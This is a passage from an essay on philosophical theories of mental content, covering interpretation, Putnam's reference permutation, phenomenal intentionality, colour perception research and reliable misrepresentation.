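Some theorists combine inference with causation. Carey (2011), in *Precis of the origin of concepts*, divides content into reference, which on some theories depends on causal connections between symbols and things, and narrow content, which concerns the concept's role inside the mind. On such a theory, Mary's two concepts can refer to one man and differ in narrow content. Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that nothing seems to ensure that the two factors match. A symbol might refer to water and yet have the inferential role of the number four. Such a mismatch is less likely if the inferences help to maintain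 the causal link. Beliefs about tails, for example, help people recognize dogs and so help to maintain the link between dogs and the symbol D, whereas inferring from D that something is an even number would not.

### The interpretation that makes best sense

Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets people whose language she does not know. She observes which sentences they accept and when, and looks for meanings that make most of their beliefs true and their actions reasonable. Davidson thought that what people mean and believe is whatever a fully informed interpreter could discover in this way. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed something similar for animals and machines. We work out what a system ought to believe, given its situation and purposes, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett held that if such predictions succeed well enough, the system really has those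 beliefs.

Unlike causal accounts, interpretation can assign a belief to someone without finding a vehicle for it. Dennett reported a designer's complaint that a chess program thought it should get its queen out early. This description helped predict the program's moves, though no such rule was written into it. Interpretation also handles the fox at dusk fairly easily. The woman calls to it, is surprised when it runs away, and says that she was wrong. Her behaviour makes more sense if she thought it was a dog than if she thought it was a dog or a fox.

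The obvious worry for a naturalist is that interpreters have thoughts of their own. One can reply that there need not be an actual interpreter, only facts about which interpretation fits best. But fit depends on what it is reasonable to believe and do, and it is unclear whether one can define reasonableness without mentioning content.

Davidson's account also relied on causes. He wrote that, in the simplest cases, an interpreter must take a belief to be about what causes it. His answer to the distality problem was that if a child and a teacher both respond to a dog, they are responding to the dog because the causal chains that end in their different retinas meet there. The chains also share earlier causes, such as the neighbour leaving the gate open, so Davidson needs to add that the nearest shared cause is the relevant one. His answer also doesn't cover a creature that lives alone, since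 no other creature shares the causes of its responses. This is a serious drawback for anyone who thinks that toads see things.

Dennett used the example of a thermostat to explain how an interpretation might become definite. A simple thermostat could also control the water level in a tank, so little in the device makes its states about a room's temperature. As one adds ways for it to sense the room and act on it, fewer other surroundings would suit it. This fit between the system's organisation and its surroundings is close to structural similarity, though Dennett's test is whether the interpretation predicts what the system does. Putnam argued that adding more of this kind of fit never singles out one set of objects.

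### Cats, cherries and mats

Suppose *f* pairs each thing in the world with exactly one thing, so that nothing is left over. It might pair the spaniel with a teapot, the teapot with a fox, and the fox with the spaniel. Now reinterpret the language. If a name *a* referred to a thing, let it refer to whatever *f* pairs with that thing. If a predicate *F* applied to a thing, let it apply to that thing's partner. Under the new interpretation,

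*F*′(*f*(*a*)) is true if and only if *F*(*a*) was true.

The spaniel's name now refers to the teapot, but "is a dog" now also applies to the teapot, so "The spaniel is a dog" is still true. If we reinterpret relations in the same way, true sentences about what is next to what also stay true. This applies to words the method that completed the match in the music class. So even a complete list of true sentences does not determine what any of the words in them refer to.

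One might require the interpretation to make sentences true in the right circumstances, not just in the actual world. Putnam's example in *Reason, Truth and History*, in which he varies the reference of "cat" and "mat", meets this requirement.

| Circumstances | "Cat" refers to | "Mat" refers to | Is "A cat is on a mat" true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat is on a mat, and a cherry is on a tree | Cherries | Trees | Yes |
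| A cat is on a mat, but no cherry is on a tree | Cats | Mats | Yes |
| No cat is on a mat | Cherries | Quarks | No |

The sentence is true in exactly the same circumstances as usual, but in the actual world "cat" refers to cherries. Davidson accepted that reference is indeterminate in this way, because he thought that a theory of meaning can be tested against the evidence only through whole sentences. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to explain why the woman's thought is about a dog.

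A causal theorist answers that "cat" refers to cats because cats, not cherries, cause people to use the word. Putnam replied that this is "just more theory". The sentence "Cats cause people to say 'cat'" also contains words, and we can reinterpret "cause" and the others so that the sentence remains true when "cat" refers to cherries.

David Lewis and Michael Devitt both answered that Putnam's objection mistakes what the causal theorist is proposing. On her theory, *causation* connects words with things, and the sentence describing that connection does not have to, just as fire would produce smoke whatever the word "produce" meant. A defender of Putnam might say that this seems right only if "causation" already refers to causation, and ask what makes it so. The causal theorist can answer that causation connects that word with what it refers to, as it does for any other word. This answer is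 circular as an argument against somebody who doubts that words refer at all, but not as an explanation of how they refer. She still has to say *which* causal relation fixes reference, since foxes at dusk and patterns on the retina also stand in causal relations to D.

Lewis relied on more than causation. In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), he argued that some things and properties are more eligible than others to be what words refer to. Being a cat is a fairly natural property, unlike being a cherry in some circumstances and a cat in others. The correct interpretation best balances making what people say true against giving their words natural meanings. Like causation, naturalness is a constraint that the world imposes, so reinterpreting the word "natural" does not remove it.

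Lewis explained natural properties partly through resemblance. Things that share a natural property are alike in some respect, whatever anybody thinks about them. A cherry and a cat share the property of being a cherry or a cat, but they need have nothing interesting in common. So on this view similarity helps to fix reference, but the similarity is among the things thought about, as with Putnam's same-liquid relation.

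Naturalness can rule out gerrymandered properties, but it can't always settle which particular thing a word refers to. Suppose the universe were perfectly symmetrical, with a duplicate of everything on the other side. Swapping each thing with its duplicate would preserve every natural property and relation, so an interpretation that made the swap would fit the woman's words as well as the original and be just as natural. But light from only one of the two spaniels reaches her eyes. Ockham's point about the two whitenesses therefore applies to naturalness as it did to likeness.

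### What it is like to think of something

There is something it is like to see a red apple, which philosophers call the phenomenal character of the experience. Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued in 2002 that some content comes from phenomenal character alone. They imagined two people whose experience is exactly alike throughout. Without assuming how much of it is accurate, we can say that things seem the same way to both, and so that they share some content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the argument two premises:

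1. Some intentional content consists in phenomenal character alone.
2. Phenomenal character consists only in factors inside the thinker.

It follows that some content consists only in factors inside the thinker. Horgan and Tienson accept that an apple may cause an experience of red, but they deny that the apple, or anything else earlier in the causal chain, is part of what makes the experience what it is.

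If Horgan and Tienson are right, Davidson's Swampman can see trees from the moment he appears, provided he is conscious. Their view also explains why a person usually knows what she is thinking without investigating her past. It does less well with states that nobody experiences, such as the activity in a rat's brain that guides it to food. It also does less well with names, because Luke's thought about Peano might feel just like a thought about Gödel. Horgan and Tienson extend their view to abstract thoughts, such as the belief that there are more than ten Mersenne primes (primes that are one less than a power of two, such as 31), but it is much less obvious that such a belief has a distinctive feel than that seeing red does.

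The argument limits what theories like Fodor's explain, but it does not refute them, because they offer only sufficient conditions for content. Dretske and the philosopher Michael Tye reject the second premise. On their view, what an experience is like depends on what it represents, which in turn depends on the environment. Seeing red, they hold, feels the way it does because the experience tracks a property of surfaces. Two people with the same brain activity but suitably different surroundings could then have different experiences, which many find hard to believe.

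### Colours in the brain and on surfaces

Colour is a good test of this reply. Many who accept it identify a surface's colour with its reflectance, the proportion of light it reflects at each wavelength. Adam Pautz argues that people's judgements of how similar colours are match activity in the brain much more closely than they match reflectances. Surfaces with very different reflectances can look exactly the same. Red and violet light come from opposite ends of the visible spectrum, yet most people find red and violet more alike than red and green, which are closer in wavelength.

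In *Decoding and Reconstructing Color from Responses in Human Visual Cortex* (2009), Brouwer and Heeger used a scanner to record people's brain activity while they looked at eight colours on a screen. They then used a computer program to predict from the activity which colour the person had seen. The predictions were better than chance, which was one in eight, in several visual areas. They were most accurate in V1, where most visual signals first reach the cortex. But colours that look alike did not produce the most similar patterns of activity in V1, as they did in two later areas, V4 and VO1.

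So the area that carried the most recoverable information about the stimulus was different from the one whose structure matched the way colours look. Similarly, the ordinary and scrambled thermometers were both reliable, but only the ordinary one was orderly. In 2009, Howard and colleagues found a comparable match for smell. Odours that people rated as more alike produced more similar patterns of activity in one part of the brain's smell cortex.

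The colour experiment supports only part of Pautz's argument. It compared brain activity with a standard map of how colours look, but not with the reflectances of surfaces, so it must be combined with other evidence to show that brain activity matches colour appearance better than reflectances do. A match between activity and appearance also does not show that the activity makes the colours look as they do.

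Pautz imagines two people who have the same light-sensitive cells in their eyes and whose inner states track the same reflectances. Later stages of processing differ between them, so they sort colours differently. It is natural to think that colours also look different to them. If so, what their inner states track does not fully determine what their experiences are like.

Alex Byrne and David Hilbert defend the view that colours are reflectances by grouping reflectances according to their effects on the eye. Roughly, a surface counts as reddish if it reflects more of the light that excites one type of cone cell than of the light that excites another. Violet and red surfaces can then share a real property, though only creatures with eyes like ours would care about it. This helps with ordinary colour judgments, but less with Pautz's pair, whose cones are the same, unless the difference in their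 later processing changes which groups of reflectances their states have the function of tracking.

The evidence is no better for a resemblance theory on which colour experiences represent reflectances. If the similarities among brain states do not match the similarities among surfaces, resemblance cannot connect an experience of red with a red surface. The similarities among brain states instead match similarities in how things look, roughly as one would expect on Locke's view of colour.

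### Getting it wrong every time

Some philosophers conclude that surfaces have no colours. If they are right, colour experience is always mistaken in the same way. Mendelovici calls this reliable misrepresentation, and the example of intrinsic heaviness has the same form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that she needs only the possibility of such cases. A state that nothing ever makes true could not have the content it seems to have on a theory that ties a state's content to something it regularly tracks. A theorist could avoid this result by insisting that surfaces are coloured, but Mendelovici objects that we should not use a theory of content to find out whether colours exist.

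In a 2013 reply, Artiga defended theories based on function. He argued that they allow most cases of reliable misrepresentation, since a state can fail to perform its function repeatedly in the same way. For example, a frog in a laboratory full of pellets would be wrong every time it snapped. He also argued that these theories don't commit anyone to a view about whether colours exist. He accepted that they exclude cases in which everything works as it should and the state has still never been correct, but denied that this is a defect. In 2016 Mendelovici replied that a theory should allow even these "clean" cases.

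Artiga's answer is convincing about the frog. The clean cases are harder to answer, because it seems possible that natural selection favoured a simple, useful and completely false way of seeing things. But Mendelovici also needs to explain what gives such a false representation its content, if nothing it has ever responded to does.

### Resemblance again

Ott (2016), in *Phenomenal Intentionality and the Problem of Representation*, argues that those who base content on conscious experience have not explained what connects an experience with what it is about. They say that an experience with a "squarish" character is about something square. On their view, content depends only on what the experience is like, so the connection between the character and the shape cannot be causation or biological function. It must be an internal relation, one that holds just because of the intrinsic properties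 of the two things, as *having more mass than* does. Ott thinks only resemblance fits this description, so that a squarish experience is about square things because both are in some way square.

One could say instead that representation is just truth, so that an experience of a mossy boulder represents a mossy boulder if one is there. Ott objects that someone can be wrong about the moss and still be thinking of the boulder. So something must connect parts of the thought to parts of the world even when the thought as a whole is false.

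It is hard to understand how an experience could be square. Ott appeals to Descartes's idea that a shape can exist in the mind in a special way, and admits that much about this is obscure. Descartes's idea has the same difficulty as Aquinas's claim that the form of a sheep exists "intentionally" in the soul. Ott also allows that the resemblance might be an isomorphism between relations within the experience and relations among the object's parts, which would not require the experience to have a shape.

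He answers the objection from symmetry by arguing that resemblance determines only what an experience is about, not what makes it a representation. An experience counts as a representation because it is conscious, or because it belongs to a stream of experience that changes in an orderly way as the person moves and explores. A cube is not conscious and has no stream of experience, so it does not represent anyone's experience of it.

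A further objection is that everything resembles everything else equally. Satosi Watanabe proved a version of this, the Ugly Duckling theorem, by counting shared predicates. If every possible group of birds drawn from two cygnets and a duckling counts as a property, there are eight properties, including the empty group. Any two of the birds share exactly two of these, the pair and the whole trio, so no two are more alike than any others. Ott replies that not all predicates are genuine properties, much as Lewis replied to Putnam, and that the relevant similarities are those that capture a person's attention. A naturalist would also have to explain attention, because attending to a shape already seems to be a state about that shape, but Ott does not claim to offer a naturalistic theory.

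Ott invites readers who cannot accept the appeal to resemblance to treat his argument as a refutation of the whole programme. I think many readers will find his reply weakest on how a thought can be about one particular thing, since an experience of a black cube fits every black cube. Ott points out that Jane, the woman in his example, also sees moss and trees around her boulder, and that far fewer scenes match all of this over several minutes. But an exact duplicate of the whole scene would still match, and Ott says that anyone who bases content on experience alone must accept some lack of specificity. A causal theorist can say that Jane sees this boulder because it is the one under her hand.
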